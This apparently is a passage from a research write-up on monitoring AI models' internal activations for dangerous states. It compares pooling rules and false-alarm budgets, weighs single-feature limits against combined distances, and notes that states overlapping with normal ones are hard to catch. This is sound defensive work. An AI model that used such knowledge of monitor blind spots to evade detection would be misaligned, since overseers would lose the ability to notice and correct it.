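An operator who doesn't know how long a dangerous state will last can combine several pooling rules. In the example with 10,000 tokens, the monitor could use the mean, the ten-token window and the maximum together, with a third of the 1% false-alarm rate for each. It would then catch about 85% of the one-token spikes, almost all the ten-token bursts and 99% of the slight lasting rises. The maximum alone caught 89% of the spikes, so adding the other two rules lowers that rate by only about four percentage points.

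It is less clear whether danger tends to appear in few features or many. Llorente-Saguer found that harmful prompts were easiest to detect using only the ten most informative activations, fewer than 1.2% of the total, and that detection got steadily worse as more were added. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests on failing agents, by contrast, no single latent performed nearly as well as the distance over all activations. The harmful prompts may share a narrow template, which could explain why so few activations were enough to detect them. Because the evidence is mixed, it remains safer to run both a limit on single features and a combined distance.

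More elaborate statistics are unlikely to help detect dangerous states that overlap with normal ones. Before deployment, an operator can stage some dangerous cases and run the probe test suggested earlier for the quirky models, to find out whether the problem is in the features or the statistic.
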